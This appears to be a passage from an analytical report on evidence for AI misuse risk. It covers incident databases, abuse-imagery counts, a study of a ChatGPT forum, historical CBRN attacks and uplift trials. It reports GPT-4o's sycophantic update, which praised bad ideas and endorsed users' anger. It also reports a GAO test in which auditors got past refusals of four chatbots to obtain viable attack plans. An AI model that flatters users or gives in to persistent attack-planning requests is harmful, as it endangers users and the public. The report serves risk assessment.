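On 16 November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828. The OECD monitor, whose newest entry was dated 12 November, listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. The tenfold difference is probably due more to the OECD monitor's automation and inclusion of hazards than to any difference in the harms the two set out to cover.

The OECD's incident records have grown quickly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. A footnote warns that growth in records is not the same as growth in actual incidents, because media coverage and collection methods also change. The report's summary table omits this warning, and its entry on criminal misuse states that "incident numbers continue to rise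 rapidly".

The number of records depends on three things:

records = harmful events × share that reach the news × share the database captures

Records rose by a factor of 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, but an increase in news coverage could produce about the same growth with no change in harm. For example, if there were 13,500 harmful events in each year, journalists reported 20% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and the database captured every reported event, it would contain 2,700 records for 2024 and 4,590 for 2025.

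The OECD states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this also doesn't show whether harms are increasing. The share could fall even if they were, because newspapers might be running many more stories about other topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

The AI Incident Database has the same problem on a smaller scale, which its editor acknowledges. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. However, about 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, where fake videos around an election had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. These entries account for more than a third of the increase, and for 14 of the 25 entries under political influence operations. Someone who took the list at face value might overestimate Kosovo's share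 of AI propaganda worldwide.

New entries may also describe old events. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021. To get a sound count, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) screened the OECD's records for actual harm, merged duplicates across three databases, and dated each incident by when the harm began, where the records gave that date. These steps correct for duplicates and delays, but they can't recover harms that nobody reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the databases hold only public or voluntary reports, mostly with little detail about causes.

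A single record can still help someone build a threat model. Atherton's batch includes three attacks in 2025 in which the attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT: a mass shooting at Florida State University, a stabbing at a Finnish school that injured three pupils, and a teenager's attempt to stab an officer at an Israeli police station. If the allegations are true, some attackers consult a chatbot first. The records don't show whether the chatbot made any difference. They also leave out people who discussed an attack with a chatbot and then gave up, so they can't show how often such conversations lead to violence. All three records entered the database about a year or more after the attacks.

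### Counting abuse videos and asking children

Some organisations measure a particular harm directly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts assess material that they find or that others report to them, and count what breaks UK law. In January 2026, the charity reported finding 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

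The charity also expressed the change as a rise of 26,362%. This is calculated correctly, but it is very sensitive to the 2024 count of 13. If analysts had found 13 more videos in 2024, the rise would have been 13,131%, about half as large, with the same number of videos in 2025. Even if the underlying rate in 2024 had been constant, chance could easily have produced a count anywhere from 7 to 22, which would put the rise between about 15,500% and 49,000%. The percentage is also not a sensible basis for forecasting, because a second rise of the same size would mean about 910,000 videos in 2026.

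The absolute increase of 3,427 videos is a better figure to report, because a few more or fewer in 2024 would barely change it. But it counts only the videos analysts found, so it can rise because one offender uploads hundreds of videos or because analysts search harder. Better searching is unlikely to explain a change from 13 to 3,440, though, and video generators improved greatly over the period. A low count is weak evidence that a harm will stay rare when current tools can barely produce it and the next ones will produce it easily. A developer who cited the 13 videos in early 2025 as evidence that the problem was tiny would have failed to anticipate the increase.

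UNICEF, with Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation, ran household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries. From the results, published in February 2026, it estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some countries, the estimate was one child in 25.

A survey of this kind samples a known population, so it can estimate how common a harm is, and it includes children who never told the police or a journalist. In a random sample of 1,000 children, a rate of one in 25 (4%) would mean 40 children, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Inaccurate answers probably cause larger errors. Some children don't know that such an image exists, others won't tell an interviewer, and a few may blame AI for an ordinary edited photograph. A single survey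 also can't show a trend.

The AI Incident Database added 12 entries worldwide on synthetic sexual imagery between May and July 2026. One entry may cover many victims, but no plausible adjustment for this would bring 12 entries a quarter close to 1.2 million children a year. If news reports miss this much of a harm that is common and illegal, a lack of reports about rarer kinds of misuse is weak evidence that such misuse isn't happening.

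### A warning on a ChatGPT forum

People also describe how AI affects them without being asked. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. They wanted to know whether public posts could reveal effects that nobody had thought to measure.

The researchers converted each post into an embedding and used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring themes. The autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each embedding from a few items in a shared list, in this case at most four out of 128. A language model then named the themes and labelled the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8%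 in April 2025.

To see when these trends changed, Dai and colleagues fitted straight lines that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. Both themes turned upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The match is less striking than it sounds, because the nearest other dates on which the lines could have bent were in January and late July. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and they mention that ChatGPT's memory feature had arrived in April.

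Dai and colleagues then asked when someone watching the forum could have noticed the change. An ordinary statistical test run every day will eventually raise a false alarm, so they used a sequential test that keeps the chance of ever raising one below a set limit, here 10%, however long it runs. The test raised an alert when there was strong evidence that a theme's frequency was more than 5% above its past average. An analyst following three themes would have received the alert for therapy on 29 October 2024, and one following all 64 themes in the monitoring system would have received it on 17 December. Broad public discussion of GPT-4o's behaviour began in late April 2025, about six months after the earlier date.

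The result depends on choices that are easier to make in hindsight. Dai and colleagues chose to track therapy because they knew it had turned out to matter. Gratitude towards ChatGPT set off an alert at about the same time, and they concede that it might not have seemed important. The list of themes also had to be recent. The therapy test never raised an alert when the list was built from the first 16 weeks of posts. With a list from September 2023, the closest theme was medical and psychological advice, and some versions of the test raised no alert until May 2025.

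An alert also shows growth, which doesn't necessarily mean harm. One in five posts about therapy was also a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, a rate more than 11 times the forum's average. An analyst reading these posts in October 2024 would have seen many satisfied users. The press had already noticed the trend. Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article on AI therapy from 25 October, four days before their alert. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its safety document for GPT-4o that August.

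Somebody at OpenAI could therefore have recognised at the time that the signal justified investigating and writing a test, though it did not prove that users were coming to harm.

The forum also showed how strongly some people felt. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints Dai and colleagues identified involved emotional engagement. Chatterji and colleagues had estimated that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social-emotional issues. The forum exaggerates how common such use is because people post about what upsets or excites them. But counting messages understates how much this use matters to the people involved.

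### How flattery became a safety test

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with whatever they said, praising bad ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger. People posted examples on social media, and OpenAI restored the earlier version within days.

OpenAI explained the failure in a post on 2 May. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions. It promised to add such an evaluation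 and to let behavioural problems block a release.

Over the summer, newspapers reported on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. In October, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, figures that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. OpenAI claimed roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

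False alarms could account for much of such small percentages, as with Anthropic's estimates of severe disempowerment. The figures also include people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been distressed even without it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline pre-release safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It reported results for both new areas with GPT-5.1 the following month.

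The sycophantic update was one of several causes, and the lawsuit may have mattered more. Either way, evidence of harm to the public led a developer to change what it tests. The developer did so without a capability threshold, even though emotional reliance isn't a tracked category in its framework for catastrophic risks. The change came about a year after the earliest forum alert and six months after the rollback.

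### What carries over to misuse

A developer could respond to evidence of misuse in the same way. Anthropic's tests of drone software, which followed its own investigations, are a partial example. The sycophancy episode also shows that the evidence can come from outside the company, and that a company's internal measures can all be misleading at the same time. OpenAI's live trial measured whether users were pleased, which would not reveal misuse, because an attacker who gets good help will also be pleased.

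The precedent works best for misuse that is common and that victims notice, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes. Victims complain, banks keep records, and surveys can estimate how many people are affected. A developer that waits for this evidence will allow some harm, but it can still correct its tests in time to prevent much more.

Mass-casualty attacks lack nearly all the features that made the GPT-4o problem easy to find. The update reached a vast number of people within days, and they had no reason to hide what they saw. The therapy theme averaged only about four posts a day even at its November 2025 level, but a statistical test could detect it because the posts continued for months. Ten people planning attacks over a decade would produce no such trend, and they would avoid posting about their plans on Reddit. OpenAI could also fix its mistake by restoring the old model, but withdrawing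 a model after an attack would not undo the deaths. The World Internet Conference report recommends rapid response for frequent harms with limited effects, and evaluation before release for harms whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. Public reports of the second kind of harm will usually arrive too late to prompt that evaluation.

Incident reports can improve a test that a developer has already decided to run. Attacks like those in Florida and Finland kill or injure far fewer people than the attacks that the companies' frameworks cover, but they happen more often, and courts and police may recover the attacker's conversations. Those conversations could show whether a chatbot discouraged the attacker, ignored the warning signs or helped him continue. A developer that tests its models with simulated users could then base some of those users on real attackers.

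## Historical studies of people who attempted mass harm

People attempted mass murder long before chatbots existed, and historians and terrorism researchers have studied many of them. Their work provides evidence on how often people attempt such attacks and what usually stops them, two parts of a threat model that usage records and incident counts barely inform.

### What attackers choose

START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, maintains the Global Terrorism Database. The database records more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023), and about three-quarters of them involved explosives or firearms. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found 353 chemical attacks in the database. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist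 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Together, these counts amount to about one chemical or biological attack for every 500 attacks in the database.

START also keeps a smaller database of events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. It includes plots that police stopped or plotters abandoned, so it provides some evidence about failed attempts. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of these involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all the biological attacks have used toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so they couldn't cause a pandemic.

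The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, so their combined deaths fall short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The totals are approximate, and Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, counted 980 deaths in an earlier edition of the same database. One attack may account for most of the injuries. Binder reports at least 5,845 people injured over the whole period, and Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the number injured in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack at more than 5,500.

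Estimates of how often people attempt biological attacks depend on what researchers count. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes its figures from a 2015 study that separated terrorism from ordinary crime.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Ideological events involving biological agents, including plots, 1990–2024 | about 132 | 3.8 |
| Binder | Attacks and attempted attacks only, 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
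| *From pandemics to preparedness* | Terrorist attacks, 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Bioterrorism incidents, 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Biological crimes, 1990–2015 | 24 | 1.0 |

The figures for attacks agree well at about one a year, but using that rate in a risk calculation would greatly overstate how often people attempt an attack that could kill thousands. Many incidents in such counts are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people.

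The number of attempts also varies widely from year to year. Binder attributes the surges in CBRN attacks to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place in areas with an active insurgency. The database contains no more than ten events for any year since 2017, and all the attacks since 2021 were in Ukraine or Russia. A 35-year average is therefore close to the count in few individual years, and one new organisation could make it badly wrong as a forecast.

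### Degrees, grudges and access

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of the attacker's training. START has a separate database of 541 individuals who used or sought CBRN materials, including ordinary criminals. It records the education of 148 of them, of whom 105 had at least some university education. This is weak support for Anthropic's assumption, because the education of the other 393 is unknown. Journalists are probably more likely to mention a chemistry degree than the lack of one, so the 148 may well be unusually educated. Binder judges overall that attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

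The database also doesn't show the expected link between skill and deaths. Twelve individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in all, and only one of the twelve was known to have an advanced education. None had an ideological motive. In START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, the researcher Lauren Pinson says lone actors and small cells "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

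Terrorism databases leave out most criminals who attempt mass harm for financial or personal reasons. The Global Terrorism Database, for example, excludes crime for profit, personal disputes and most US school shootings. The first 71 cases in START's database of criminal chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, included 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries. Individuals were responsible for 87% of the cases. Many attackers released CBRN materials among the public to punish an employer or a business rival, and some hurt far more people than they intended out of ignorance or indifference. Insiders appear repeatedly in these cases, including people who took materials from work.

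An insider with a grudge differs from the novice in the threat model because his job gives him access to materials. A developer could easily add such an insider to its simulated users, and should probably test whether a model detects when a user who mentions his workplace keeps returning to the harm he could do there.

### A rich cult that failed at biology

The best-studied attempt at mass killing by a private group is Aum Shinrikyo's. The group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is based largely on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) uses that study to examine why the biological programme failed.

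In 1990 and 1993, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released what they believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous organism, and would probably have failed at several later stages even if it had. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). By contrast, he said, an appropriately trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Aum's chemists did succeed, and the cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

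Poor management also held back the cult's weapons projects. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, changed priorities on a whim, and the projects suffered from short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties. A better-run group with the same money might have got further. Bleek therefore finds the case both reassuring and worrying, and warns against generalising from one very strange cult.

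Aum also persisted for five years between its first failed release and the subway attack, responding to failure by trying again or changing weapons. Asahara even concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A threat model that assumes attackers will lose interest after a setback may be right about most of them but wrong about the few who persist and cause mass harm.

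### What written instructions leave out

Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that audiences at his talks on bioterrorism almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack if these weapons were easy to make. He never found his own answer satisfactory. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) offers one in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the book he was reviewing. She argues that developing such weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expected, however much they spend. She reached this view by comparing the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's.

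Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation centres on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task and find hard to put into words. Scientists' written procedures are therefore incomplete. A laboratory that adopts a procedure usually has to modify it, seldom records the changes, and often needs a visit from someone who has made the procedure work. Because the knowledge depends partly on individuals' skills and partly on colleagues knowing whom to ask, some of it is lost when a team breaks up. Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, also emphasised tacit knowledge in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013).

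On this account, how an organisation is run can matter as much as its scientists' talent. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) summarises the book's comparison of the Soviet and American programmes. Soviet planners imposed rigid procedures, and secrecy and political interference led staff to focus on following them, or even to fake results. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisation, poor coordination and low priority. An earlier article by Ouagrham-Gormley, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge among the people working on it. This difficulty also applies to terrorist groups, which have to hide all their work.

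If this is right, written questions test a model on the kind of knowledge that was least often missing. That is a serious criticism of many biological tests, but the history supports it less strongly than it may seem to. Bad management and missing know-how slowed the Soviet Union but didn't stop it from producing hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The state programmes also failed by the standards of armies, which wanted large numbers of reliable weapons. A group content with one crude attack would need less. And with five programmes that each faced several obstacles at once, we can't tell how much each obstacle contributed.

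### Whether AI could replace the missing colleague

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tacit-knowledge objection. They accept that developers' tests largely omit physical skill and access to laboratories. But they think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, partly because expert virologists don't seem to treat it as a much greater obstacle than others. They also point out that tacit knowledge includes the experience that lets a scientist guess why an experiment went wrong, and a model can have a version of that. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and leading models had done better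 by June 2025.

AI may weaken the argument about organisations even more than the argument about skill. Secrecy hampers a programme because many people have to share knowledge without being noticed. One person who can ask a model for advice needs to recruit, coordinate and trust fewer colleagues. Anthropic's cyber cases suggest that AI already lets a few skilled people do the work of a large team. Nobody has shown the same for laboratory work, but if it happened there, the obstacles Ouagrham-Gormley found in large organisations would be weaker evidence about small ones.

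A tutor still can't give someone manual laboratory skill. An automated laboratory, in which robots carry out experiments that a customer specifies, might remove part of that limit. Tin and colleagues expect AI combined with automation and robotics to make biological agents potentially more lethal. However, an automated laboratory that serves outside customers has an owner who can check who they are and what they order. An attacker who used one would need less manual skill but would have to get past the owner, at least while few people own such equipment.

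Ouagrham-Gormley does not think that AI overcomes the barrier. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, new tools create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve. Eden and colleagues treat this as an open question for each technology. For gene editing, they ask exactly when tacit knowledge is still necessary, how often the tool goes wrong, and why. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work can answer some of these questions for AI. Historical cases can't, because none of the attackers had AI, but experimenters can use those cases to decide which obstacles to include in a trial. Giving every volunteer an equipped laboratory and a competent supervisor removes several of these obstacles.

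### What government auditors tested

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, chose scenarios closer to the record of actual attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. After consulting experts, the auditors chose a bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. In both bomb tests, the plan involved a vehicle.

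When a US watchdog tested four popular AI chatbots, each produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack in less than 12 hours. All four also refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the auditors got past these safeguards every time. The auditors judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions some errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which the event wasn't taking place.

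The result shows that safeguards on widely used products could fail against a persistent user, but it is much weaker evidence about uplift. Anthropic questioned whether the platforms gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope. This baseline is important because people built vehicle bombs long before chatbots existed. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the auditors also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. An investigator who plans attacks as part of his job may also poorly represent an angry amateur.

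Neither scenario appears by name on the main developers' lists of catastrophic risks. Developers have a reasonable case for leaving the bomb off, since a single bomb rarely kills anywhere near thousands of people. But most attackers choose explosives or firearms, and the three people in the AI Incident Database who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before attacks in 2025 used a gun or a knife. A developer that wants to know how its model is most likely to contribute to a death should test for these methods under a separate policy.

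Some plotters also switch from CBRN to conventional weapons. Of the 32 CBRN plots that Binder knows were abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. One British couple first planned to use a toxin, then turned to a bomb. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens but helps with explosives might therefore push a plotter from a weapon he would probably have failed to make towards one he could make. Binder notes that a government might prefer not to discourage some CBRN plots for this reason, depending on its chances of detecting them. A developer that tests each weapon separately, with a new simulated user each time, won't see what happens when the same user switches weapons.

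### People who never entered the record

Aum shows how easily an attempt can go unrecorded. The authorities didn't notice its releases in 1990. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the cult had disbanded in 1994, its biological programme might well be missing from every database.

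Which cases get recorded depends on who publishes. More than a third of the individuals in START's database were active in the United States, and Binder thinks the main reason is probably the openness of American courts. Chinese authorities reported 24 events in 35 years, 22 of them by a single group in 1998. Actual attempts in China are unlikely to have followed that pattern. START uses only public sources, so plots that intelligence services stopped quietly are also missing.

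There have been too few of the most serious attempts to estimate their rate reliably, even if the record is complete. Binder and Ackerman (2021) object in *Pick Your POICN* that most research on CBRN terrorism relies on theory or a handful of prominent cases. Their database helps researchers study common events, but it can't make up for the small number of rare ones. Bleek counts only two known private efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the 2001 letters. Suppose that two is the right number for the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, and that such efforts occur independently at a steady rate. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from one effort every five years to one every 145. A risk estimate that uses this rate inherits that thirty-fold uncertainty, even before accounting for AI.

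The hardest group to study is the people who wanted to attempt an attack but never began because they thought it was beyond them. The historical record looks the same whether there were many such people or none. Suppose, for illustration, that there were nine for every person who tried. If AI persuaded a third of them that they could succeed, the number of attempts would quadruple. If there were none, AI could raise the number only by giving new people the wish to attack.

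The spread of the internet partly tests whether a lack of information was holding back many would-be attackers. If it was, attempts should have risen after about 2000, as vastly more people gained access to scientific papers and advice. Binder finds that ideological CBRN events have generally declined since then, despite a resurgence during Islamic State's campaign. This is probably the best historical evidence that information alone wasn't the main obstacle. However, better policing could have hidden an increase, and papers help only people who can understand them and know what to look for. An AI model that tutors people patiently might help some whom the internet didn't.

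Researchers could learn more about this group by interviewing attackers who chose ordinary weapons. Binder suspects that some of them first considered a chemical or biological attack and gave up, which public records would rarely show. He thinks interviews with imprisoned and released attackers would add a great deal to START's data, although they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. Danzig and colleagues were able to interview members of Aum. For a threat model, the most useful questions would be which weapons a person rejected, why, and whether he thinks a chatbot would have changed his mind.

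## Experiments with human participants

Historical cases can't show how much a capable AI model would have helped the attackers. Researchers can investigate this with an uplift trial, in which they give some volunteers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. Similar experiments measure how well models persuade people. These comparisons can isolate the model's effect very well, but it is harder to know how far results from paid volunteers doing a harmless task apply to people who want to cause mass harm.

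### How an uplift trial works

In a good trial, researchers assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, the AI group might attract the more skilled or determined ones, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of those traits from the effect of the model. Since it would be unethical to ask anyone to make a weapon, researchers choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. They also register the main outcome before they start. If they could choose from 20 outcomes afterwards, on average one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the model had no effect.

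*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) argues that uplift should become a core measure of AI safety. It lists nine public tests of how much models help people with harmful tasks, and their standard is poor. Four give no sample size, two others had ten or fewer people in each group, and only OpenAI's 2024 trial published its data. The results also vary a lot. In one of Anthropic's tests, people drafting plans to acquire a weapon scored 2.1 times as high with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as without it. A later Anthropic report gave a ratio of 1.5, which was not statistically significant, for the same model on the same kind of task.

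Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to compare people with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

In the invented example of novices in a laboratory, where 4 in 100 succeeded without AI and 6 in 100 with it, U is 1.5. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contribute anything. If the model does better alone than with a person, the person is not getting all the help it can give.

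When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new capability, but in a small trial it could easily be chance. Suppose the model is useless and 4% of people succeed either way. With 25 people in each group, the chance that nobody in the comparison group succeeds is 0.96²⁵, or 36%, and the chance that at least one person with the model succeeds is 64%. Both would happen in 23% of trials, making U infinite even though the model is useless. Researchers should therefore publish the number of successes alongside the ratio.

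The paper's statistical advice is based on the premise that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Trials should have enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. When a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should run an equivalence test, in which they state in advance which effects are too small to matter and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. This is sound, but a lot depends on the threshold they choose. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold uplift as a possible threshold, whereas a ratio of 1.5 was enough to add 200 expected deaths per decade in the invented example.

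They also propose a way to check stand-in tasks. Researchers would score tasks on features such as the expertise and time they require, then trust a stand-in only if results on it predict results on similar tasks. But for now, choosing a stand-in remains a matter of judgement. Researchers can do this check with harmless tasks, but the full procedure also requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also unclear how well a stand-in must predict other results, because the main text suggests that it should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%.

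### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and can't replicate by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

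The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. The table combines that result with the rates for single tasks from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

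| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences on the core tasks was statistically significant, though cell culture came closest. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without. That difference is significant, but the comparison isn't fully random because participants chose whether to keep attending. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

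The trial turned out to be too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even some hindrance, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

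The result makes a fivefold uplift on such tasks very unlikely, but it is quite compatible with a 1.5-fold or twofold uplift, so whether it is reassuring depends on the developer's risk threshold. "No significant difference" correctly describes the main outcome, but it is misleading as a summary of the whole trial.

The results also show that a threat model that multiplies the average success rates at each step can seriously underestimate how many people would complete them all. If the three core tasks had been independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all of them. The actual shares were several times higher. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and the most capable people probably did well at several tasks.

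Logs and surveys suggest why AI didn't help more. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling them. Participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at cell culture. Over half the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, which surprised the researchers because the task is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. At least for a basic technique, some of that knowledge seems easier to get from videos than historians of weapons programmes would suggest.

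### What the volunteers did not have to do

Hong and colleagues made several things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models answered without safety classifiers. The tasks were separate exercises, some simplified, and nobody had to combine them into a complete project. Other conditions were harder than an attacker might face. Participants had 156 hours, could not study the tasks at home, and could not ask anyone for help, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had years, money and trained staff.

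A longer trial could change the result in either direction. AI mostly helped people make faster progress, so the internet group might catch up if it had six months. But the AI group got further, so it might be first to finish the remaining steps.

An attacker's motivation is harder to reproduce in a trial. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Paying people to return leaves little chance to see them give up, so the trial could hardly detect whether a model keeps a discouraged attacker going. The survey evidence on motivation is slight and mixed. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If would-be attackers are as optimistic as the group without AI, AI could increase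 the number of attempts even if it does little to help them succeed.

### Results that age with the models

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and ended in August 2025. Those models were already old when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do now. It is still useful as a baseline, and as evidence that models' high scores on biology tests didn't translate into large gains for novices in the lab.

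How quickly the result goes out of date depends partly on why people failed. A better model can correct a wrong DNA sequence, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already make fewer such mistakes. Clumsy technique may improve more slowly. DNA assembly was one of the two core tasks that most people failed, so better performance on it alone might raise the completion rate considerably.

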